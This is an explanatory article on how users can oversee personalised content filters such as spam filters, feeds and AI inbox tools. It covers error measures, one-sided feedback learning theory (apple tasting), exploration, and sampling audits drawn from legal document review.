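# Human oversight of personalised AI filters

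## What a personal filter does and what overseeing it involves

A personal filter is software that selects which emails, posts, videos or documents are relevant enough to show one person. Spam filters do this for email, recommendation algorithms do it for social media, and AI assistants now do it for whole mailboxes. Anyone who receives more than they can read needs a filter, but it will keep some items they would have wanted from reaching them. Overseeing a personal filter means monitoring what it does and being able to correct it. This is difficult because much of the evidence of its mistakes is among the items it has hidden.

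### How a filter works

The software gives each incoming item a score that estimates how likely the user is to want it. Many filters then show only items that score above a threshold. Feeds mostly rank items instead, with the highest scores at the top, so the effective threshold is the point where the user stops scrolling. The software adjusts later scores based on what the user does next, such as opening an item, ignoring it or complaining about it.

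A filter can produce its scores in several ways. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), a study of filters that people build for their own use, describes systems in which users write lists of phrases, train a model by labelling examples or, more recently, give a large language model a description in ordinary words. Big platforms rely more on a user profile, the filter's stored representation of what a user wants. *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, 2019) describes a prominent type of recommender in which the profile is a set of recorded preferences and the software also draws on the behaviour of a larger community of users.

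Some of those preferences come from explicit signals, which are actions meant to inform the filter, such as pressing "not interested". Others come from implicit signals, ordinary behaviour that the filter treats as preference. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019) mentions stopping a video partway, skipping a recommended item and playing a song several times. Implicit signals require no effort from the user, but they are easy to misread. Jannach and colleagues give the example of a gift purchase, which goes into the buyer's profile even if the buyer has no interest in the item.

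Rakova and Chowdhury describe the cycle formally, following an earlier model by Jiang and colleagues. At step *t*, the model θₜ shows the user a list of items, *a*ₜ. The user, whose current interests are μₜ, responds with clicks, *c*ₜ. The next version of the model, θₜ₊₁, depends on *a*ₜ and *c*ₜ, and the user's next interests, μₜ₊₁, may depend on them too. Items outside *a*ₜ don't affect the update, so the filter gets feedback only on what it showed. This limitation is known as one-sided feedback.

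### Three filters in use

A spam filter estimates the probability that a message is junk and moves messages above a set threshold into a separate folder, which the user can open. Designers have tended to set this threshold high. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2004) describes an early filter that used a threshold of 0.999.

A social media feed ranks posts and usually has no such folder. The user sees the top of the list and, as Jannach and colleagues point out, may not know that the selection is personalised.

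The newest filters use a large language model to read the messages themselves. Google's AI Inbox, a view inside Gmail, turns incoming mail into suggested to-dos, such as a bill and its due date, and short topic summaries, with links to the source emails. Mehta (2026), in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, reported in October that Google was extending it to business accounts, though only in English and in the US; owners of personal accounts need a paid AI subscription. According to Google's January 2026 announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, the software identifies a user's "VIPs" from the people they email often, their contacts list and the content of messages. These signals are mostly implicit, but users can also give explicit ones by using buttons to rate or remove an entry.

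AI Inbox also receives mail that another filter has sorted first. According to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, it draws only on Gmail's Primary tab, so even an urgent message cannot appear in AI Inbox if Gmail has sorted it into Promotions or Social. Losses compound when filters run in sequence. If each of two filters passes on 90% of the relevant items it receives, the user gets 81% of them.

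In Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026), a reviewer who used AI Inbox for a few weeks found it useful but erratic. It picked out a warning about unauthorised parking from an email with the subject line "A new post has been added to the wall", which the reviewer might well have ignored. But when the reviewer and a partner received the same email, AI Inbox sometimes highlighted it for only one of them. The reviewer thought that it "probably filters out too much" and wanted a way to name the emails that should always appear. Personalisation is meant to produce some differences between people, so the mismatch does not prove that the filter made an error, but it does give a user reason to check.

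ChatGPT leaves more of the wording to the user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers have been able since August 2026 to set up a task that responds when a new Gmail message arrives, for example by summarising an email announcing that registration has opened. The user sees no score. Their written instruction serves as the threshold, and they learn how strictly the model applies it by trying it out.

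OpenAI also built a daily briefing that chose its topics from past chats, ratings, written requests, connected apps and news (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Pulse*). Begeek's *ChatGPT lance un hub dédié pour gérer les tâches programmées* (2026) suggested in June that scheduled tasks could soon replace it. Such briefings are especially hard to check because the news, unlike a mailbox, has no complete list of what came in.

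### Counting the errors

Suppose a person receives 1,000 items a day, of which 50 are relevant. The filter shows 60 items, and 45 of those are relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 45 | 15 (wrongly shown) | 60 |
| Hidden | 5 (misses) | 935 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A miss is a relevant item that the filter hid. A wrongly shown item is an irrelevant or unwanted one that it let through. Three proportions describe how common these errors are:

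- **Precision** is the share of shown items that are relevant: 45 of 60, or 75%.
- **Recall** is the share of all relevant items that the filter showed: 45 of 50, or 90%.
- **Elusion** is the share of hidden items that were in fact relevant: 5 of 940, or about 0.53%.

The five things the filter wrongly hid are one in ten of the things this person wanted to see and one in 188 of all the things it hid, so the misses look serious or negligible depending on the denominator.

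Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a filter works. This filter is 98% accurate, handling 980 of 1,000 items correctly, but a filter that hid everything would be 95% accurate. Fawcett calls accuracy an unrealistic and misleading way to judge a spam filter, partly because some errors are worse than others and partly because the mix of mail keeps changing. In one month of one user's mail, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%.

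Such swings can change precision even when the filter stays the same. Suppose that on a quiet day only 10 of the 1,000 items are relevant, and the filter treats relevant and irrelevant items as before. It shows 9 of the 10 relevant items and about 16 irrelevant ones. Precision drops from 75% to about 36%, and to the user the filter seems to have got much worse overnight.

### What an error costs

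A wrongly shown item wastes a few seconds, while a wrongly hidden one (a miss) may be trivial or may be a job offer. Fawcett, who calls a miss a "false positive" because in spam detection "positive" means spam, notes that the damage also depends on what happens to hidden mail. If the filter permanently deletes a message, the user has no trace of it, but if the filter moves it to a folder, the user can still find it. But Ken Schneider, the chief technology officer of the mail-filtering company BrightMail, argued that losing even a small amount of legitimate mail defeats the purpose of filtering, because users then start reading through the spam folder.

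Fawcett found that designers had mostly just picked a number for how much worse a miss is than a piece of spam in the inbox. The programmer Paul Graham in effect counted a miss as twice as bad. Androutsopoulos and colleagues tried ratios of 1, 10 and 100. A data-mining contest in 2003 allowed entrants to lose no more than 1% of legitimate messages, compared with the 10% lost by the filter in the example, but its organisers gave no reason for the limit.

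The choice matters because the relative harm of the two errors sets the threshold. Let a miss be *k* times as bad as a wrongly shown item, and let *p* be the probability that an item is relevant. Hiding the item has an expected loss of *kp* and showing it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the filter should hide it only when *p* is below 1/(*k* + 1). With *k* at 1, the filter should hide anything that is more likely irrelevant than relevant. With *k* at 10 the threshold falls to about 9%, and with *k* at 100 to about 1%. By the same arithmetic, a spam threshold of 0.999 implies that one lost message is as bad as 999 pieces of spam.

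In the example of 1,000 items, suppose a looser threshold would show 108 items and catch 48 of the 50 relevant ones. It would miss 2 relevant items and wrongly show 60, compared with 5 and 15 at the stricter setting. The stricter setting is better for someone who puts *k* at 10 (a weighted error total of 65 against 80), but the looser one is better for someone who puts it at 100 (260 against 515). The filter and the mail are the same in both cases, so no amount of testing would let the developer determine which setting is right.

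Fawcett concluded that only the end user knows the consequences of a filter's mistakes, so users should be able to say roughly how serious each kind of mistake is and have the filter adjust. People seem to want this kind of control. In a laboratory experiment with 16 social media users, Wang and colleagues found that participants valued being able to trade precision against recall. The controls Google lists for AI Inbox include a switch to show or hide it and buttons for rating single entries, but no setting for how strict it should be.

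Fawcett also supposed that, for spam, these costs vary between users but perhaps not over time. It is harder to accept that they stay the same over time for relevance in general, because a letting agent's newsletter that is usually clutter becomes useful when its reader needs a flat.

### Oversight as a loop

Engineers use a model called supervisory control to describe a person in charge of an automatic process, and have applied it to aircraft, chemical plants and power generation. A computer runs the process continuously, while a human operator gives it occasional instructions and keeps receiving information from it. Thomas Sheridan gives the supervisor five tasks: planning what to do, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring the result, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from experience. Rakova and Chowdhury draw on his work and apply this model to recommender systems,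 where the list of recommendations serves as the operator's display and the user's feedback serves as the controls.

Everyday oversight of a personal filter is a loop in which the user sees what the filter does, judges whether it was right, corrects it, and verifies that the correction worked. People can drop out at any point. Jannach and colleagues report a survey about an Amazon feature that lets customers stop a past purchase from influencing their recommendations. About 75% of respondents found the option clear or could guess its meaning, but only about 8% had ever used it. In a follow-up with different participants, about a quarter said it would take too much effort, and another quarter feared bad consequences such as irreversible changes to their profile. This fear is reasonable when users cannot check what a correction did. Jannach and colleagues observe that systems typically do not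 act on ratings immediately, and that a rating may have no effect the user can recognise.

The comparison with a plant fails at the seeing stage. A plant operator has independent instruments, such as a gauge that shows the tank's temperature whether or not the control computer is working properly. The user of a filter sees mostly what the filter passes on. In the example, the user sees the 15 wrongly shown items and can work out precision by counting. The 5 misses don't appear on the screen, so the user can't tell whether there are 5 or 50. Working out recall and elusion requires information from elsewhere, which often arrives by accident, when a colleague asks about an unanswered email or a partner mentions a notice that only one of them saw. Wang and colleagues note that social media users discover filtering mistakes as they browse. With a filter that hides things, browsing will mainly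 reveal the items wrongly shown.

Checking a filter may also influence it, because opening a doubtful video to judge it may count as interest in similar videos, whereas reading a gauge does not change the temperature. Sheridan's supervisor begins with a plan, but according to Wang and colleagues, people who set up a content filter typically have only a vague intuition of what they want and refine it once they see the filter at work.

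Rakova and Chowdhury redraw the same diagram with the positions reversed, so that the model is the supervisor, the user's clicks are its display and the list of recommendations is its means of control. Both drawings fit the underlying model equally well. Whether a user who presses feedback buttons is in charge therefore depends on how much they can find out about the filter's errors and how far the buttons change what it does.

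## Why a filter rarely learns about the relevant items it hides

With one-sided feedback, a filter can learn from the irrelevant items it shows but usually not from the relevant items it hides. Learning theorists have studied this problem since the 1990s. They have worked out how many mistakes it forces a filter to make, and how far a filter can reduce them by occasionally showing an item it would otherwise hide.

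### The apple tasting model

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) gave one-sided feedback its standard mathematical form. The name comes from a toy problem in which someone judges apples by their looks and can check each judgement only by biting into the apple. For a personal filter, showing an item to the user is equivalent to biting into the apple.

In the model, *T* items arrive one at a time. Each round *t* has three steps:

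1. The learner (the part of the filter that adjusts to feedback) receives the features of an item, *x*ₜ, such as its sender and wording.
2. It outputs a prediction, *ŷ*ₜ, which is 1 for "show" and 0 for "hide".
3. If *ŷ*ₜ is 1, it receives the true label, *y*ₜ, which is 1 if the item is relevant and 0 if not. If *ŷ*ₜ is 0, it receives nothing.

The learner makes a mistake whenever *ŷ*ₜ differs from *y*ₜ, even if it gets no evidence of it. In ordinary online learning, called the full-information setting, the learner receives the label in every round.

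The simplest version of the model also assumes that one fixed rule, from a known set of possible rules, determines every label, so the user's tastes never change and the user never mislabels anything. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) call this the realizable setting in *Apple Tasting*. The items may come in the worst possible order, as if an adversary had picked them. This is pessimistic for most mail, though less so for spam. Long and colleagues also analysed a simpler method for items that arrive at random.

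### How a wrong estimate survives

Suppose a filter shows the first five messages from each sender, and after that shows a sender's mail only if at least half of the messages it has shown from that sender were relevant. The user wants 60% of the messages from a housing association and 40% of those from a shop.

There is a 32% chance that two or fewer of the association's first five messages will be relevant. If that happens, the filter hides everything the association sends from then on. The filter gets no more labels, so its estimate doesn't change, even though the user would want six in ten of the later messages.

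The shop has the same 32% chance of a misleading start, in which three or more of its first five messages are relevant. The filter then continues to show the shop's mail, so it keeps receiving labels. The share of relevant messages drifts down towards 40%, and once it drops below half, the filter hides the shop's mail too. The error about the shop is therefore temporary, while the equally likely error about the association is permanent.

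Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, proved a more general result about what they call a greedy learner, which refits its model to all the labels it has after each round and then shows whatever the model rates above the cut-off. In their construction, a tenth of the items form a group that shares no features with the rest, and the group's true value is just above the cut-off. Because the early labels are noisy, there is a fixed chance that the learner will place the group below the cut-off and never see another label from it. Later labels can't correct this mistake because they all come from other items, so the expected loss grows in proportion to time.

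This result depends on the housing association's messages sharing no features with other mail. If they use the same words as other mail that the user opens, labels on that mail can raise the estimate again. Lasting misses are therefore most likely among items that resemble nothing the filter shows, such as mail from a new correspondent or in a language the user rarely receives.

Some algorithms are especially vulnerable to one-sided feedback. The Perceptron, a classic method for training a classifier, adjusts its weights only after a mistake. The only mistakes it can register here are wrongly shown items, so every adjustment lowers the scores of similar items. In *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, Sculley (2007) found that this could severely impair such learners. People who write their own filtering instructions have a similar problem, because they tighten the wording when they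 see clutter get through but don't see what the tighter wording hides.

### Showing some hidden items anyway

The standard remedy is exploration, which means showing some items that the filter would have hidden, in order to learn whether it was right. Long and colleagues found a way to add exploration to any ordinary learner. In the version that Raman and colleagues give, it works like this:

1. Run the ordinary learner on the new item.
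2. If the output is "show", show the item.
3. If the output is "hide", show the item anyway with a small probability *p*, and otherwise hide it.
4. Whenever the user sees an item, pass the label back to the ordinary learner.

The best value of *p* depends on how many mistakes the ordinary learner would make if it received every label. Let *M*₊ be the most items it would wrongly show and *M*₋ the most relevant items it would miss. Exploration wrongly shows at most about *pT* extra items. The filter discovers each miss with probability *p*, so it makes about 1/*p* misses for each one it can learn from. It stops missing relevant items after learning from at most *M*₋ misses, so it misses at most about *M*₋/*p* in total.

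A higher *p* makes the first cost larger and the second smaller. Their sum is lowest when *p* is √(*M*₋/*T*), where each comes to √(*M*₋*T*). The expected number of mistakes is then at most

*M*₊ + 2√(*M*₋*T*).

If someone receives 1,000 items a day for 100 days, *T* is 100,000. If *M*₋ is 10, the filter should show 1% of the items it would have hidden, and the bound is *M*₊ plus 2,000 mistakes, an average of 20 extra mistakes a day. Over 400 days, the extra mistakes rise to 4,000, an average of 10 a day. The total keeps growing, but the daily rate falls. With full feedback, the same learner would make at most *M*₊ + 10 mistakes, however long it ran.

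This calculation requires a developer to know *T* and *M*₋ in advance. Another of the original methods, which Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020) describe in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, updates the probability as it runs, setting it to √((*m* + 1)/*t*), where *m* is the number of mistakes found so far and *t* is the number of items tried. If the filter has found no mistakes, the probability falls from 10% after 100 tries to 1% after 10,000. If it has found three mistakes after 10,000 tries, the probability is 2%. A falling rate makes sense when a user's tastes are fixed, but changing interests are a reason to keep exploring.

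### How many mistakes are unavoidable

Whether a cleverer method could stop the number of mistakes from growing depends on what the user might want. For example, a user might want all mail except that from one sender, and the filter doesn't know at first which sender that is. A filter that starts by showing everything makes one mistake, receives the label and is right from then on.

A user might instead want mail from only one unknown sender, who could be any of an unlimited number. With full feedback, this is just as easy, because the filter can identify the sender after one mistake. With one-sided feedback, the filter must either show mail from senders who are probably irrelevant or risk hiding mail from the one the user wants. Raman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, every learner makes at least about √*T*/8 mistakes on this problem. One-sided feedback is therefore most damaging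 when relevant items are rare, which is also when people most need a filter.

They showed that every noise-free problem falls into one of three classes. The worst-case number of mistakes either stays below a constant, grows in proportion to √*T*, or grows in proportion to *T*, in which case the filter never really learns. With full feedback, only the first and third classes are possible. Any problem that can't be learned with one-sided feedback can't be learned with full feedback either, so one-sided feedback makes some tastes slower to learn but doesn't make any impossible to learn, provided that the filter explores.

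A constant number of mistakes can still be large. If only one of 500 known senders is wanted, a filter that shows mail from every sender it has not yet ruled out might make 499 mistakes before it has ruled out the rest.

Real labels are noisy, so Raman and colleagues also studied regret, the number of mistakes a learner makes beyond those of the best fixed rule. They proved that the lowest achievable worst-case regret is between √(*LT*/8) and 3√(*LT* ln *T*), which settled a question that Long and colleagues had left open. Here *L* is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that a worst-case sequence can force on the best deterministic learner with full feedback and no noise. With *L* at 10 and *T* at 100,000, the bounds are about 350 and 10,200 mistakes, so the result is more useful for showing how regret grows than for predicting it in a particular mailbox. Regret from noisy labels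 also grows roughly as √(*LT*) with full feedback, so one-sided feedback adds little to the worst-case rate when labels are noisy.

A drawback of random exploration is that the filter may show one message and hide an identical one. A developer can sometimes replace the random draw with a count. In the case of the one unknown sender, the filter can count how many of each sender's messages it has hidden and show one when the count reaches √*T*. Raman and colleagues showed that this rule makes at most 1 + 2√*T* mistakes. If *T* is 10,000 messages, the filter would show a message from a sender after hiding 100 of that sender's messages, and would make at most 201 mistakes.

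They conjectured that some deterministic method would work for every learnable problem of this noise-free kind. Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved this in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, with a bound on the order of √(*LT* log *T*). This is larger than the bound for randomised learners by a factor of only √(log *T*).

All of these results assume that the filter must judge items in the order they arrive. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) studied a learner that has all *n* items from the start and chooses the order in which to judge them. They compare this setting to a company deciding which applicants to interview. For personal filters, the model fits a backlog or an archive better than a live inbox.

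A filter can make far fewer mistakes if it chooses the order in which it judges items. Suppose a user wants to see every invoice above a certain amount but has not told the filter which amount. If the invoices arrive in the worst order, each new one can fall between the smallest amount known to be relevant and the largest known to be irrelevant, and the filter can keep making mistakes indefinitely. A filter that has all the invoices at the start can show the largest first and work down. Its only mistake is to show the first irrelevant invoice, after which it hides the rest.

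Devale and colleagues found four possible rates in the noise-free case: constant, growing no faster than log *n*, about √*n*, and *n*. When the user wants mail from only one of an unlimited number of senders, the rate is still about √*n*. Changing the order doesn't make a rare relevant item much easier to find.

### Exploring where the filter is uncertain

Purely random exploration is as likely to show an obvious advert as a borderline message. Sculley found that in practice the apple tasting method could request more labels than it needed, and that two other approaches could work significantly better, even when relevant items were rare.

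One approach requests a label with probability *b*/(*b* + *z*), where *z* is the item's distance from the cut-off and *b* is a setting. If *b* is 1, an item at distance 1 has a 50% chance and an item at distance 9 has a 10% chance. The other approach uses a margin-based learner with no deliberate exploration. This learner also adjusts when it gets an item right by a narrow margin, so a relevant item that only just got through can raise the scores of similar ones.

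*Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) cites several studies of related problems in which greedy learners learned enough because the items varied so much. These results are compatible with the proof that greedy learners can fail, because that proof relies on a group of items that has nothing in common with the others. A filter that judges mail by its wording may benefit from this variety, but one that judges mail only by its sender will not.

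Grant and Leslie favour methods that explore where the model is uncertain. In Thompson sampling, the software draws one set of tastes at random from those that fit the labels so far, then acts as if that set were correct. When only three of a sender's messages have labels, the draws vary widely, and some will lead the software to show the next one. Almost no draws will do so once 300 have labels and nearly all of those are "irrelevant".

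In two of their simulations, of 500 and 1,000 rounds, a mostly greedy learner that chose at random 10% of the time kept adding avoidable losses to the end. Another method gave so much weight to uncertainty that it showed almost everything. In the longer simulation, it had a recall of 100% but a precision of only 53%, while Thompson sampling had a precision of 89% and a recall of 88%. Thompson sampling did worse in a third simulation, where most items were close to the cut-off. Its precision was 13% and its recall 56%, compared with 49% and 85% for the mostly greedy learner. But the greedy learner's losses varied much more from run to run, because it sometimes settled on a bad early estimate.

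Jiang and colleagues add a bonus for uncertainty to each item's score and show the item if the total is above the cut-off. They compared this method's guarantees with those of a filter that shows everything during a training period and then stops updating. Under these guarantees, their method needs about four times as many rounds to halve its average loss, and the other filter needs about eight times as many. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* continues the research on methods of this type.

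### What exploration costs the user

The filter in the earlier example receives 1,000 items a day and hides 940 of them, including 5 relevant ones. If it showed a random 2% of the hidden items, the user would get about 19 extra items a day and would see a relevant one among them about once every ten days.

| Share of hidden items shown | Extra items a day | Time to find one miss | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
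| None | 0 | Never | 75% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 40 days | 70% |
| 2% | 19 | 10 days | 57% |
| 10% | 94 | 2 days | 30% |

At any of these rates, the user sees 187 irrelevant items for each hidden relevant item that exploration uncovers. If recovering that item were the only benefit, exploration would be worthwhile only for someone who considered missing a relevant item at least 187 times as bad as seeing an irrelevant one.

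The larger benefit comes from correcting the filter. Suppose the rescued message leads the filter to restore a sender who writes one relevant message a week. That prevents 52 misses over the next year. Someone who considers a miss ten times as bad as a wrongly shown item would accept up to 520 wrongly shown items to prevent them, far more than the 187 it took to find the message. If they considered the two errors equally bad, they would accept only 52, so the search wouldn't be worthwhile. It also wouldn't prevent future misses if the daily misses have nothing in common.

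Exploration is also slow for any particular sender. At a 2% exploration rate, a weekly correspondent whose mail the filter has been hiding would wait an average of 50 weeks for a message to get through. Exploration can find misses faster if it targets hidden items close to the threshold. If 3 of the 5 daily misses were among the 100 closest, showing 19 of those 100 each day would reveal a miss about every two days, for the same amount of reading.

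### Where real users depart from the model

Users can recover some of the email a filter hides by searching for a missing message, opening the spam folder or looking for an item after hearing about it from a colleague. The filter can learn from these recoveries without showing any extra clutter. In the example, a user who recovered one miss in twenty would find one every four days, more often than 2% exploration would. But people search for messages they expect, such as a booking confirmation, and won't look for a job offer they had no idea was coming. Random exploration is as likely to find the job offer as the confirmation, and so is sampling hidden items to measure errors.

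Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006) note that most spam filters already run at settings that lose very little good mail. Such a lenient threshold provides some exploration, because borderline items reach the user, who can label them, but a relevant item with a very low score stays hidden.

Other people's reactions can partly make up for the missing feedback, because a message that the filter hides from one person may reach thousands of others. These reactions are least useful where tastes differ. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) examined messages that some users reasonably consider spam and others want. It concluded that even an optimal filter would perform poorly on them unless it took individual preferences into account. Adding a simple model of each user, which could work with incomplete feedback, helped the filter catch as much as 40% more spam.

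The model's assumption that showing an item reveals its label is less realistic, since users often ignore what they see. If the user in the example responded to only one relevant item in five, exploration at 2% would produce a usable correction about every 50 days instead of every ten. Exploration could even do harm if the filter counts silence as a sign of irrelevance, because a relevant message that the user was too busy to open would then reinforce the mistake exploration was supposed to correct. Developers can adjust for noisy feedback, but *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) notes that one standard correction requires the noise rate, which is unknown in real use, and that real feedback is also delayed and biased towards some errors.

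A filter could avoid some of this ambiguity by requesting labels from the user. In separate work on spam, Sculley studied filters that can do this immediately after classifying a message. A label is clearer evidence than no response, but the user still has to look at the message to provide one, so exploration still takes effort, although outside the inbox.

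## How a user can check the items that were filtered out

Exploration can reveal a filter's misses. A user who can open the hidden items can also check them directly, but reading them all would defeat the purpose of filtering. Lawyers have the same problem in document review, where one side in a lawsuit has to find the relevant files in a huge collection and hand them over. They let software select the documents, then read a random sample of the rest to estimate its elusion (the proportion that is relevant).

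### How many hidden items to read

The sample has to come from the hidden items. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels on shown items alone cannot put any useful limit on the number of misses. Two users could agree about everything the filter shows, even if one wants none of the hidden items and the other wants all of them. Their labels would be identical, so any method that used only those labels would give both users the same answer.

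In the example from the first section, 5 of the 940 items hidden each day are relevant, so a hidden item picked at random has a 0.53% chance of being a miss. If the user pools the hidden items from many days and reads *n* of them at random, the chance of finding no misses is (1 − 5/940)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 5/940) ≈ 562.

The user therefore has to read about 560 hidden items for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. At five seconds each, that takes about 47 minutes. If the user samples only from a single day's 940 items, they would need to read about 420 items, because each irrelevant item they rule out raises the share of misses among the rest.

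A cleverer sampling plan can't reduce the number of labels needed by much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that ruling out *m* misses among *N*₀ hidden items takes a number of labels proportional to *N*₀/*m*, even if the user chooses each item based on the previous ones and also reads everything the filter showed. Methods that need fewer labels have to rely on assumptions about where the misses are.

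### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the user reads 300 hidden items and finds no misses. If elusion were *e*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *e* is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. The user can therefore be 95% confident that elusion is at most 0.99%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

An elusion of 1% amounts to 9.3 misses a day. Since the filter shows 45 relevant items a day, recall could be as low as 45/54.3, or about 83%. The filter in the example has a recall of 90%, and a sample of 300 items it filtered out would contain no relevant ones about one time in five.

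The same clean sample is much weaker evidence when relevant items are scarce. On the quiet days described earlier, only 10 of the 1,000 items are relevant, and the filter shows 9 of them and hides about 975 items in total. If every day were like that, a clean sample of 300 would still be consistent with as many as 9.7 misses a day and a recall as low as 48%.

Larger samples usually contain some misses. The user who reads 562 hidden items should expect to find about three misses. If they find three, the 90% confidence interval for recall runs from about 78% to 97%. This is narrow enough to detect a filter that loses half of what the user wants, but not to distinguish a recall of 85% from one of 95%.

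### Why repeating the test invalidates it

A user who finds that the filter wrongly removed an item will probably correct the filter and test it again. Legal teams often do the same when they review documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes a practice called "accept on zero", in which a team samples the unread documents and stops if none of them is relevant. Otherwise, the team uses the sample as training data, continues the review and tests again later. The paper explains that this practice is biased, because the team is most likely to stop when a sample happens to look better than the collection it came from.

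A filter with an elusion of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-item test, which is the risk the user accepted. If the user tests it ten times and the corrections in between make no difference, the filter has a 40% chance of passing at least once, and the clean sample will look just as convincing as one from a single test.

One solution is to decide on the number of tests in advance and divide the risk between them. With five tests, each with a 1% risk of error, the user would need a clean sample of about 460 items per test instead of 300. Each test also needs new items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that once a failed test has influenced the design of a filter, the user can no longer use the labels from that test to certify the result.

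Lewis and colleagues offer a different solution, which a user could adapt to set a filter's threshold. The user collects 14 relevant items at random from unfiltered mail and keeps them out of the filter's training data. They then lower the threshold until all 14 would get through. If recall were below 80%, the chance of all 14 getting through would be less than 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, so the user can be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%. If 5% of mail is relevant, the user would have to read about 280 items to find the 14.

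The drawback is that one odd item among the 14 could force the threshold very low and let far too many items into the inbox. With a larger set, the filter can hide one item out of 22, or two out of 30, with the same guarantee. In one of the document reviews that Lewis and colleagues simulated, the longest of 100 runs required 14 times as much reviewing with 14 items as with 30.

### The dispute over sampling in legal review

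Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, accuse vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating what samples can show. A typical claim is that a sample has a margin of error of 2% at 95% confidence, which means only that it contains about 2,400 documents. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, say this is why the legal industry developed an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399.

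The 2% margin applies to a proportion of all the documents sampled, such as elusion. The margin for recall is wider because recall is estimated only from the relevant documents in the sample. If 5% of the documents are relevant, a random sample of 2,400 from the whole collection contains about 120 relevant ones, and the margin for a recall of 90% is about 5 percentage points. A sample of 385, which vendors describe as having a 5% margin, contains about 19 relevant documents and has a margin of roughly 13 points for the same recall. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating recall to within 5 points takes about 385 relevant documents, which means reading about 7,700 documents if 5% are relevant, or 38,500 if 1% are.

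Grossman and Cormack conclude that recall is useful for comparing methods under controlled conditions but can't certify a single review. Lewis and colleagues think it can if the team uses a valid rule and reviews a large enough sample. A personal filter runs for years, which gives its user more time for sampling than a lawsuit allows. Someone who read ten random hidden items a day would read 3,650 in a year and find about 19 misses, although the filter and the person's interests might both have changed by then.

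Grossman and Cormack also complain that reviewers often know how someone has already classified a document, and that this influences their judgement. A user who opens a folder labelled "Spam" has the same problem. Software could avoid it by mixing hidden items with shown ones and asking the user to judge them without showing which were hidden.

The argument resumed in 2026, after the law firm Redgrave reported that a generative AI tool had found 88% of the relevant documents in a test, while an older machine-learning tool had found 64%. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, note that these figures come from a random sample of 1,000 documents, of which only 73 were relevant. The 95% confidence intervals are 78–94% for the generative AI tool and 52–75% for the older one.

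Their main objection is that Redgrave's two figures were not comparable. The figure for the older tool included only documents that junior lawyers had also approved, while the figure for the AI tool involved no such approval. Recall was 88% for the AI tool and 97% for the older one before the lawyers' review, and 59.5% and 64% after it. The lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so human review caused most of the older tool's apparent losses.

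People also judge the same item differently at different times. Cormack and Grossman cite an archivist who judged the same documents twice. Depending on the category, the documents marked both times made up between 60% and 81% of those marked at least once. If someone with this much overlap marks equally many items each time, they mark only 75–89% of their original choices again. A filter that perfectly reproduced a user's earlier judgements could therefore appear to have a recall of 75–89% when the same user checked it later.

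### Checks that need less reading

A user can read less by sampling only the hidden items that scored just below the threshold. *AISysRev* (Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool that uses language models to select research papers, reports that the models are prone to errors in boundary cases. Suppose, as in the previous section, that 3 of the 5 daily misses are among the 100 hidden items closest to the threshold. The user would then need to read about 98 of these items, pooled over several days, for a 95% chance of finding a miss, compared with 560 from the whole hidden pool. But this sample excludes the two daily misses with lower scores, so finding no misses in it doesn't put an upper limit on the total number.

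If the scores are accurate probabilities, software can estimate the misses without more reading by adding up the scores of the hidden items. A hundred items at 3% and 840 at 0.24% add up to about five expected misses. Yang and colleagues use this method to decide when to stop a document review, but warn that its assumption rarely holds exactly. If a filter has wrongly learned that a sender is worthless, that sender's messages have scores close to zero and add little to the estimate. The estimate can also be too high. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of several such methods in which this one overestimated the number of relevant documents. Simulated reviews that aimed for 70% recall had reached 98% by the time they stopped.

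A user can also run a second filter and inspect the items on which the two filters disagree. In 2000, Wolinski, Vichot and Stricker described such a "control filter" in *Using Learning-based Filters to Detect Rule-based Filtering Obsolescence*. They worked for Caisse des Dépôts et Consignations, a French financial institution that sorted about 1,000 news items a day into 100 topics. An administrator wrote the rules for each topic by hand but couldn't monitor them all, and the rules became outdated as the news changed.

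For each topic, the team trained a neural network on the rules' past decisions. The rules matched particular terms, while the network learned which words tended to appear together in relevant articles. If the rules rejected an article but the network gave it a high score, the administrator looked at it. This revealed articles that referred to CDC by its street in Paris, rue de Lille, and articles about the internet that used new vocabulary. It also produced false alarms, such as articles about a bank in a similar line of business. Wolinski and colleagues didn't measure what share of the wrongly rejected articles their method found.

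The control filter can find a familiar subject under a new name because the surrounding words stay the same. But it learned from the first filter's choices, so it is unlikely to find the most persistent misses, which resemble nothing the first filter ever showed.

### Language models that screen research papers

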